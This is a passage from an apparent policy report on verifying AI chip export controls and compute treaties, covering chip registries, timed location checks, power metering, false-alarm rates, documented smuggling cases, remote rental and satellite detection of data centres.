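| The owner has listed all its chips at the site | Registry | The owner leaves chips out | More power use than the listed chips can explain; unlisted chips in the racks |
| The listed chips are in the declared region | Timed replies | Someone copies a chip's key to a computer near the landmark | Too little power use at the site; nobody can produce the chip for an inspector |
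| The chips are in the declared building | Site power compared with the registry | The owner replaces the missing load with heaters or other machines | A test calculation with the site's outside link cut |
| The chips are as busy as the operator reports | Power meter | The operator runs chips slowly or picks operations that need little energy | Rerunning part of the declared work to measure the energy it needs |
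| The chips are serving users, not training | Rhythm of power and traffic | The operator disguises the training | Chip-hours that the declared work does not account for |

Someone who ships chips abroad has to get past the timed replies, any random audit and, if the shipment is large, the power meter. But only the measurements and reruns can catch someone who trains a forbidden model on declared chips in their declared location, because every registry entry and reply is genuine.

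### A declared site of 10,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia declares 10,000 H100s and says it uses them only to serve models. At full load, the chips draw about 7 MW and the whole site about 10 MW. Sites vary, so inspectors should measure full-load power on their first visit. The company could inflate that measurement by running unlisted chips that day, so inspectors should also estimate full-load power from the equipment list.

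If the expected power is uncertain by 5%, the checker cannot detect an extra 0.5 MW, enough to run about 500 chips. At a third of peak speed, 500 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations, the lowest proposed treaty limit, in ten weeks and 10²⁵ in almost two years. The undetected power could be larger, because a checker who allows for 5% has to accept any reading up to 10.5 MW. If the meter reads 5% low, the true draw could be 11 MW, enough for about 1,000 extra chips.

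An error of 5% is plausible but not well established. Kimpson and colleagues applied it to their A100 measurements, but the figure comes from Nvidia's documentation for much older chips. With this error included, they found that an idle A100 could draw anywhere within a range of 41 W. If H100s vary as much, 10,000 idle ones would add 0.4 MW of uncertainty.

Hidden work on the declared chips is harder to rule out than extra chips. Even with reruns and every favourable assumption, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out hidden work equal to 5.9% of an A100's capacity. If that scaled up directly, it would equal the work of 590 chips at this site. They leave open how the limit changes when an operator can spread work freely across many chips.

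### When the readings disagree

**All chips respond, but power is too high.** The site draws 12 MW. The surplus could come from extra cooling in a hot week, a new hall of ordinary servers, or 2,000 unlisted AI chips. A separate meter on the cooling would test the first explanation, but someone has to trace the cables to test the other two. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats an in-person inspection as the natural response to unusually high power use. Inspectors would find hidden equipment more easily if they already knew the building. Baker and colleagues suggest copying a practice from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors check a plant's design for hidden rooms, including during construction.

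**All chips respond, but power is too low.** If the site draws 6 MW, the most likely explanation is that demand has fallen and many chips are idle. But 4,000 chips might instead be running in an undeclared building across town. Their replies would still reach the landmark in time, because a circle of 50 or 100 km covers both addresses. The checker could ask the company to run everything at full load for ten minutes. Power would rise to 10 MW if all the chips were on site, but stay near 6 MW if 4,000 were missing. Electric heaters could draw the missing 4 MW, so the checker should also require the results of a calculation that needs all 10,000 chips, with the outside link cut so that chips elsewhere can't be used.

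**Some chips stop responding, but power does not change.** If 2,000 chips had left the building, power would have fallen by about 2 MW, four times the assumed error. The chips are probably still there and working, unless something else has taken over their load. A new firewall rule or a failed network switch could explain this pattern. So could a company cutting the chips off from the internet to train a model, and at a third of peak speed, 2,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in two and a half weeks. The steady power reading should partly reassure an export official, since it suggests that the chips are still in Malaysia, but a treaty inspector should treat it as urgent because the chips may be training a model. If only 300 chips had stopped responding, the change in power would be within the error, and neither official could tell whether the chips were still in the building.

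**Replies slow down.** The landmark now waits 30 ms for replies from 400 of the chips, up from 2 ms. Before any formal investigation, IAPS proposes that the checker trace the messages' route, compare it with databases of known network connections and ask the internet provider. A routing change should slow every chip that shares the connection, so a slowdown in only 400 of the 10,000 needs a different explanation. One customer might have its own network, or the company might be relaying the challenges to chips that it has moved. The 400 chips draw only 0.4 MW, too little for the power meter to show which explanation is right. If all 10,000 slowed at the same moment and the site still drew 10 MW, a network change would be far more likely than a move.

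**Traffic looks like training.** At a site declared for serving, 1,000 chips begin exchanging regular bursts of data. The company might be copying a new model to many servers, or it might have rented the chips to scientists. The power dips typical of training would be only 0.2 MW on 1,000 chips, or 2% of the site's total, and a building meter might miss them. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the target training run used 90% of the computing power, and several smaller training runs counted as normal background. Meters on individual rows of racks would be better at finding a run on a tenth of the site. The checker could then rerun a sample of the declared work and ask the company to account for the 1,000 chips' time.

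### How many alarms would be false?

If a registry lists one million chips and each gets one location check a month, some will fail to respond for innocent reasons. Nobody has published a rate for this, but at an illustrative 0.1%, 1,000 chips would fail to respond each month. If the checker identifies chips by fingerprint, the 1.2% error that Tee and Happel found for a single run would add about 12,000 false mismatches a month. Raising an alarm only after several failures in a row would sharply reduce both numbers, provided that the failures are independent.

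| Cause | Rate per check | One failure | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent silence | 0.1% | 1,000 a month | 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| Fingerprint error | 1.2% | 12,000 a month | 144 | About 2 |

The fingerprint row is less certain than it looks, because the confidence interval for the error rate corresponds to between 5,000 and 27,000 false mismatches a month. Even the interval for paired runs includes 15,000.

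Many failures will not be independent, because a broken chip will fail every repeat check. At the yearly replacement rate of 0.45% that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 375 of a million chips would break each month. If these are among the 1,000 silent chips, repeat checks would remove nearly all of the other 625 but none of the 375. The registry has to deal with the broken chips through owners' repair reports and checks on the chips themselves.

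Suppose that smugglers take 100 chips in the same month. After one check, 100 of the 1,100 silent chips are smuggled, or one in eleven. After a repeat check, the share is about one in five, and if owners have documented all the repairs, nearly every chip still unexplained is smuggled. Repeating the check takes time but should clear few smuggled chips by mistake, since they are unlikely to start answering again.

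Repeating a check is riskier with fingerprints, because each repeat gives an impostor another chance to pass. An impostor with a 10% chance of passing each check has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three, and a single pass would clear it.

Grouping the alarms by owner also helps. An owner of 10,000 chips should have about ten go silent each month for innocent reasons. If these silences were independent, 20 or more would occur in roughly one month in 290, so a checker that used 20 as its threshold and watched 100 such owners would flag an honest one about every three months. A network fault can silence a whole site at once, but those chips should all come back together. A thief who took five chips a month would usually keep the total below 20, so the checker also has to keep each silent chip on a list until someone accounts for it.

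Giving each chip its own power monitor would produce far more false alarms than using a single meter for the building. Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a mostly idle H200. At that rate, 10,000 chips would set off about 1,100 an hour. The building meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated gave about three false alarms a day when they judged each five-minute record separately, and about one every thousand days when they combined each day's records into a single decision.

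### Shared points of failure

Suppose that three checks each miss a certain kind of cheating 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But suppose that all three rely on the chip's secret key, and that there is a 5% chance the operator can copy it. The chance of missing the cheating is then

5% + 95% × 0.1% ≈ 5.1%,

about fifty times higher. Adding a fourth check that uses the same key would barely change the result.

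In the simplest version of the combined scheme, nearly everything would rely on the chip's signing key. The registry would identify the chip by this key, the landmarks would accept replies signed with it, and the chip would use it to sign its own power readings. Agreement among the three would therefore be evidence only that the key still works, wherever it is. Scher and Thiergart say that protecting the key is the main security issue for remote location checks.

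Firmware is a second shared weakness, and the record of built-in security is poor. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Makers can repair some firmware flaws with an update but usually cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

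Even without a technical flaw, the chipmaker could be a shared point of failure. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, it would issue the keys, write the firmware and set up the landmark servers. Its sales records would also be the natural starting point for the registry. A break-in at the company, or political pressure on it, could corrupt every part of the scheme at once.

A checker's own meter clamped to the site's power cable, an inspector's rack count and a memory maker's delivery records do not depend on the chip's key or firmware. Baker and colleagues therefore treat built-in chip features, network devices and power sensors as separate sources of evidence, and add staff who might talk as another. Staff are useful even when the technical methods work, because an operator who wants to defeat those methods needs people to tamper with the chips, and any of those people might report it. Separate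 instruments can still share a weakness if a single contractor installs and guards them all.

Agreement between the methods is also weak evidence if one of them has failed unnoticed. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set his power monitor's alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-disguised training run. It still raised an alarm for ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

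Planted cases should therefore test the whole scheme, not only the power monitor. The checker might have a trusted employee unplug ten registered chips, then see whether the right alarms follow. The analysts who watch for alarms should not know when a test is coming.

### From alarm to inspection

Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering the three methods. Timed replies would run continuously, occasional video checks would confirm the results, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites or those with unexplained anomalies. The ratings below are theirs and apply to export control.

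| Check | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | High | Not invasive | Covers only chips that are installed and connected |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Invasive mainly during set-up | Fake or AI-generated footage |
| Video walkthrough led by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staged scenes; AI-generated footage |
| Random return of chips | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a registry and secure storage |
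| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Labour and cost; staged equipment |

The rating for timed replies seems generous for a method that nobody has yet run at scale, and the method needs landmarks close enough to the border in question. But the order of the steps makes sense, because the easiest check runs on every chip and the more demanding ones run only where there is a reason.

If 400 chips are silent, the system first repeats its checks for a few days and excludes any chips that the company has reported as broken. The company can then explain the rest. If the explanation is weak, an auditor asks the company's staff to walk through the building with a camera. The auditor chooses the racks, asks to see the serial numbers of particular silent chips and has someone hold up a code issued during the call. The company can't use a recording because it can't predict these requests, but it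 might still be able to generate fake video in real time.

For sites that need repeated checks, Avellar and Grunewald describe better-protected fixed cameras. Each camera would sign its footage with a certificate stored in its hardware, and another camera would film it, recording any tampering. Laser scanners could monitor the same area, so that someone would have to fake several kinds of signal at once. Nuclear inspectors already use sealed cameras, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled ones at missile-engine test stands.

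If video leaves doubts, inspectors visit the site, and the automatic checks let them inspect far fewer chips. Suppose 200 of the 400 silent chips are missing. An inspector picking at random from all 10,000 chips would have to ask for 149 to have a 95% chance of including a missing one. An inspector picking only from the silent chips would have a 97% chance with five.

On arrival, inspectors should compare the hosts' credentials with names submitted beforehand. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Inspectors should also switch machines on and look for signs of replaced labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and a signed reply from a running chip as confirmation. Even without a list of serial numbers, an inspector could see that a building was too small to hold 10,000 chips.

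Some operators will refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, and that nuclear inspectors may already presume that refusal indicates a violation. For a site where monitoring leaves too much doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off and continuing to check that they stay off, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. The power meter is more reliable for checking that chips are off than for identifying workloads, because a site that has really shut down should draw almost no power.

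### What each use would need

Export officials may need only a registry, signed replies and occasional inspections, because a smuggler who needs a few weeks to resell chips is likely to leave a gap that monthly checks would reveal. Power meters would matter mainly where cloud companies monitor their own customers. Staffing is the larger constraint, and Avellar and Grunewald would give much of the work to exporters or to independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet.

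Treaty enforcers would have much less time to respond. If all 10,000 chips at the Malaysian site switched to training at a third of their peak speed, they would pass 10²⁴ operations in three and a half days and 10²⁵ in five weeks. Under a limit of 10²⁴, the run would be over before the checker had finished repeating its measurements or arranged a video call. Inspectors would need to be on site permanently, or instruments there would have to raise an alarm within hours. Under a limit of 10²⁷, the same site would need more than nine years, and monthly checks would be ample.

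| | Export control | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Exported chips, starting from sales records | All relevant chips, including those a country makes for itself |
| Identity | The chipmaker's key | Keys backed by checks that do not rely on the chipmaker |
| Location | Timed replies | Cameras and inspectors at declared buildings, with timing as a supplement |
| Measurements | Mostly optional | Meters and network devices outside the chips, plus reruns |
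| Time to respond | Weeks | Days or hours under low limits; longer under high ones |

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Without waiting for secure keys, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Checking what the chips do without exposing the operator's secrets is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, outlines a scheme that would require special-purpose checking hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre, verified by all sides, for running tests on confidential material. Governments would have to build both before the scheme could start, whereas an export official could begin with existing chips and servers.

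## Where do chips go missing between factory and data centre?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. In the diversion cases that Epoch AI collected, middlemen bought the chips and passed them on.

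### From wafer to resale

Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, describes chips that are designed in the United States, fabricated at TSMC and assembled into servers, which a network of resellers then trades. Companies publish little about the records they keep at each step, so the table relies on ordinary industry practice, especially for the first three steps.

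| Step | Who holds the record | Usual identifier | How the link to the next step can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Chip factory | Wafer and batch number | Outsiders do not know how many chips on a wafer work |
| Packaging | Packaging plant and chip designer | Number and key stored inside the chip | Rejected chips leave the count without proof of destruction |
| Board assembly | Contract manufacturer | Board serial number | A repair puts a different chip on the board |
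| Server assembly | Server maker | Serial number on a label | Someone moves the label to another machine |
| Distribution | Distributors, shippers and customs | Order and shipping numbers | Papers list models and quantities, and the buyer may be a front |
| Installation | Cloud operator | The operator's own inventory number | Nobody outside the company sees the inventory |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | An invoice, if there is one | The seller usually has no duty to tell the chipmaker |

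Factories keep careful records, but outsiders can't easily check how many working chips they make. A silicon wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, some of which are faulty. If a checker knows that a factory processed 1,000 wafers, but not whether 45 or 50 chips on each wafer work, the count is uncertain by 5,000 chips. Packaging removes most of this uncertainty, because only chips that pass tests go on to the next step.

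After packaging, the chip's serial number rarely appears in the paperwork. A manufacturer commonly mounts eight chips on one board, and a server maker puts the board in a case with its own serial number, which is usually the one listed on the invoice. When a server vanishes, an investigator has to ask the server maker which board it held, then find out which chips were on that board. A registry could record the chip, board and server numbers in one entry. If 500 such servers then disappeared, officials would immediately have the identities of 4,000 chips and could recognise any that later responded to a landmark's location check or arrived for repair.

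Distributors are the most vulnerable point in the supply chain, because they sell to buyers the chipmaker may never have met. American rules require exporters to trace the end users of their goods. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates smuggling networks, finds that enforcement still has gaps and calls for stronger checks on intermediaries.

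### Replicas in a rented warehouse

The alleged Super Micro scheme is the largest American case so far. In March 2026 prosecutors charged the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026), servers assembled in the United States went to Taiwan and then to South-East Asia, where workers put them in unmarked boxes for China. The scheme allegedly used replicas that would have fooled an inspector who only read labels.

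According to *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), the men placed orders through a company in South-East Asia whose executives helped supply false documents to the server maker. The men allegedly staged the replicas in a warehouse rented by the South-East Asian company. Sun sent photographs and videos of the replicas to an auditor, who was away at entertainment that the same company had paid for. Surveillance cameras recorded people using hair dryers to loosen labels.

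Sun has since pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

The indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, alleges that the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use the servers. Epoch AI puts the total at about 80,000 chips, which would have needed 80 MW even at 1 kW each, a low figure for the newer models. A registry that required every buyer to name a data centre and show a power contract could have exposed the problem before the first shipment. Recording only the owner's name would not have exposed it, because both sides confirmed the sale.

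### Chips that passed inspection and left

Chips can also go missing after they pass inspection at a data centre. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek obtained Blackwell chips from data centres in countries that permitted their sale. Dealers reportedly took the machines apart after inspection and shipped them to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that the dealers preferred eight-chip servers, which are easier to move and maintain than larger systems. The account comes from six unnamed people, and Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had no evidence of data centres being used this way.

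If the report is right, the registry and the inspection record would both have been accurate on the day of the visit. A chip would also have passed every location check until somebody unplugged it. With monthly checks, the first missed reply would come on average about two weeks after the move, when the chip was probably already in China. That alarm could still stop the buyer's next order.

An installation check is different from an audit. Epoch AI cites press reporting on a broker calling himself William who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among its diversion cases.

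### A gap of 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is under investigation, but no court has found that it smuggled anything. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and late 2025. Nvidia's count at the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, a difference of about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

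Some or all of that gap could have an innocent explanation. Chips might have been in transit, in storage, or at sites the count did not cover. A letter from Senator Cotton's office summarises a press report that American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 were diverted.

A registry would narrow the dispute to a list of 50,000 serial numbers that one owner would have to account for. Location checks would not distinguish chips still in their boxes from chips in China, because neither would respond. Inspectors could tell the difference by opening the boxes.

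C4ADS (2026) describes a web of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. A registry that listed only the company's name would not show who they are.

KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them, and said Nvidia now requires customers to use chip-tracking software.

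| Case | Registry | Location check | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro indictment | A buyer without a data centre, before the first shipment, if the form asked for one | No replies from servers that should be installed, at the first check after delivery | Machines that cannot start or sign a reply, on the day of a proper visit |
| Reported DeepSeek route | Nothing, unless someone reported the move | Silence, at the first check after dismantling | Nothing wrong on the day; missing machines at a second visit |
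| Megaspeed | Serial numbers without a declared site, once installation was overdue | Which chips replied, from the first check | Which of the silent chips were in boxes, on the day of the visit |

All these checks depend on honest record-keepers. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) quotes a report that Taiwan indicted nine people in August for allegedly helping to forge papers to cover up illegal exports. They reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. Staff in such positions might also enter or confirm registry records, so confirmation from the buyer and an outside audit would matter even when the seller is a well-known company.

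### Small orders

C4ADS also mapped two routes that carry far fewer chips. Using trade data, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each, which is close to the price of one server with eight H100s.

The other route runs through Chinese universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were usually a small part of a large contract for many products, and the sellers were often regional companies with no known licence to sell Nvidia products. In one contract, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform".

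A chip bought in China was not necessarily smuggled. The A100 was legal to export to China until October 2022, so the four chips could be old stock. A registry entry that began at packaging would settle whether they were smuggled by showing when each chip was made and who first bought it.

Location checks would struggle with orders this small, because eight missing chips would not stand out among the ordinary silences and breakdowns.

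The two routes add up to about $15 million, or 0.6% of the value in the Super Micro indictment. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips named in the available documents. Public records seem better at showing how smuggling works than how much of it there is.

### Turning cases into an estimate

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the total, including unknown cases, one by counting chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other by counting chips on sale in China.

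The diversion estimate starts from 12 alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, so two cases supply almost 90% of the evidence. Epoch AI then makes three adjustments:

1. It allows for uncertainty about whether the chips in each case reached China. For Super Micro it uses a range from half of the $2.5 billion to all of it, and for Megaspeed a range from zero to 50,000 chips.
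2. It assumes that about 80% of what the allegations describe is accurate.
3. It divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light, for which it uses a median of 25%.

At midpoint values, Super Micro contributes about 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed 55,000 and the other cases 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Taking 80% of that leaves 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives a rough estimate of 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many times, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

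The result depends mostly on the last step, the share of smuggling assumed to come to light. The rough total would be 1.5 million if that share were 10% and 190,000 if it were 80%. Epoch AI's main text gives 10% to 80% as the plausible range, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Nobody has measured the share for chips, so Epoch AI used research on tax evasion, where about 25% comes to light, and corporate fraud, where about 33% does. Removing Megaspeed would lower the rough total to about 435,000, but varying the detection rate changes it far more.

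The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Journalists found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 that year, with a typical seller handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000, close to its final estimate of 169,000 for 2024. Over both years, the median resale estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

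Epoch AI averaged its diversion and resale estimates, giving diversion more weight, to reach 660,000. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval, which is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Some of the same chips may appear in both. For example, Super Micro servers appear in the Financial Times report on $1 billion of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI uses as evidence of resale.

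Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security put the 2024 flow at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure and Epoch AI based the resale part of its estimate on the Center's method.

Even the low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents would leave a serious gap for a treaty, since it is almost 15 times the 20,000 hidden chips in the earlier example. A registry built from sales records would list these chips under companies that no longer hold them.

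### In crates and warehouses

A chip in a crate has no power, so it cannot respond to a landmark server. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024) divides smuggling into procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from a port and transshipment through other countries. A chip can pass through all four stages before its first response is due.

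American authorities have tried to track some shipments during this period. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had secretly put location devices in selected shipments of AI servers they considered likely to be diverted. Some devices were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. People who resell smuggled servers in China told Reuters that they search for the devices.

Trackers can work even if most servers don't have one. If officials hid trackers in one server in a hundred, chosen at random, a smuggler who took 100 servers would have a 63% chance of taking at least one tracker, and one who took 500 would have a chance above 99%. In practice officials put trackers in shipments they find suspicious, which should be more efficient as long as they suspect the right ones.

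A tracker in the packaging stays with the box even if the servers are taken out. The alleged Super Micro scheme moved servers into new, unmarked boxes, so a tracker in the old packaging would have kept showing the shipment at its lawful destination. A tracker inside the server avoids this problem, but the metal case weakens its signal and its battery eventually runs out. Trackers are therefore better for building a criminal case against one network than for keeping track of millions of chips.

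A registry could also set a deadline for each chip's first signed reply after delivery, but the deadline would have to be short. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants diverted more than $500 million worth of servers between April and the middle of May 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures, that is about 16,000 chips in six weeks. A 90-day deadline would have triggered the first alarm only after all of them had shipped, while a two-week deadline would have triggered it after about a third had.

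Honest buyers would often miss a two-week deadline because buildings and power connections run late. The rules could let them register a warehouse and accept visits there. An inspector could pick a few boxes at random, plug in the servers and request signed replies from them.

### When the chip stays and the user is elsewhere

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one abroad. It sends its code and data to a foreign data centre, trains the model on the chips there, and copies the finished weights home. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that want to avoid controls on physical exports.

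Trained models are easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1 TB, which an ordinary link of 1 gigabit a second can transfer in a little over two hours. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. The Malaysian government said it was checking the reports.

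The arrangement can be large and open. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, rents 32 racks of Blackwell chips from an Indonesian firm. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It put their value at more than $2.5 billion, about the same as all the servers in the Super Micro indictment.

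The Indonesian site could pass every check in the combined scheme, because the owner, the building and the chips are all as declared. The cloud company's customer records might show who the user is, unless the customer rented through a front company.

Epoch AI excludes rented chips from its smuggling estimate and notes that American rules generally permit renting them. Some senators want that to change. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, calls reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand unacceptable.

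Remote access matters less under a treaty that limits what anyone may train. If the agreement bans large training runs, a checker in Indonesia who finds one has found a violation, whatever the customer's nationality. The user's location would matter again if the agreement gave each country a computing quota.

### Traces in finished models

A model can carry evidence of the chips used to make it. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published on 12 November 2026, found traces of Blackwell hardware in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group released between April and November 2026. The four companies' earlier models matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips.

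The traces come from just before training starts, when software fills the model's weights with random-looking values. A number called a seed determines those values, and the software splits the work among many workers on the chip. In Kasanmascheff's example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81.

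On a real chip, the number of workers depends on the number of streaming multiprocessors, the groups of cores that the fingerprinting tests also used. An H100 has 132, a B200 or B300 has 148, and each chip in a GB200 or GB300 system has 152. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 2,048 workers per multiprocessor for large sets of weights. The first worker's second value is therefore at position 270,337 on an H100 and position 303,105 on a B300.

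Training changes most of the starting values, but some survive. For example, weights for symbols that never appeared in the training data may keep their exact original values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for those that reproduced the surviving values, then tested the best matches on physical chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. An H100 did the same for the older DeepSeek-V3, and neither chip reproduced the other model's rows.

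This is strong evidence about the type of chip. In a search that large, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above chance, but the strongest results for the six models were between 49 and 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The only known alternative is an AMD chip with about half its units switched off. DePue ruled that out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five.

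The same evidence doesn't show where the chips were, because a B300 in Shanghai divides the work in the same way as one in Malaysia. The individual differences that could distinguish one B300 from another leave no known trace in the starting values. The pattern also doesn't prove that Blackwell chips did the training, because one machine can create the starting values and a different cluster can train the model, although most developers have little reason to switch.

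Whether the chips were used legally depends on where they were, who owned them and how the developer got access, none of which is recorded in the model weights. In mid-November 2026 Tom's Hardware understood that Chinese companies could still lawfully rent Blackwell chips abroad. DePue estimates that each training run used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, in most cases for two to three months. A rental the size of INF Tech's would have been enough for three of the five runs he estimated, and nearly enough for the other two.

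Other evidence suggests that many restricted chips are physically in China. According to Fakti, a Reuters investigation of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company documents found projects in China worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that depended on Nvidia technology. But none of those documents links a particular chip model to a particular building.

DePue's method works only on models whose weights anyone can download, and only after their release, so any warning would come months after the chips went missing. It will probably also become less reliable now that developers know about it, because a company could create its starting values on an older chip or overwrite the unused weights before release. Where the trace survives, its best use is to check a company's declarations. If a company's registry entries listed only Hopper chips and its new model carried a Blackwell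 pattern, the company would have to explain whose chips it had used.

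## Can chips outside the registry be found?

Location checks that time a chip's response to a landmark work only if the chip responds, and auditors can sample only listed chips. Finding any others requires evidence from the buildings that house them, the electricity they use or the people who know about them. The fewer chips there are in one place, the harder they are to find.

### What a satellite can see

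Researchers already find data centres without official access. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group does this for its public catalogue. A news story or company announcement often gives only a county or town, so researchers look through free, low-resolution satellite images for freshly cleared land, then buy sharper images of the likely buildings. Cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Researchers can also use the cooling equipment to estimate a data centre's rough size. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5 m fans, implied about 210 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

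Koopmanschap and Barten tried to estimate how small a site can be and still be detectable from its cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, which requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. This equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 m². A row of cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small, since in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

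A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents typically uses air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or beside the building that are also found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but only of the outside, and a state can bar them from its airspace.

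The main test behind these sizes used a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false alarm rate, which matters because a classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads in a survey of a million buildings.

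Large data centres do not always have visible cooling. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips use more power in the same space.

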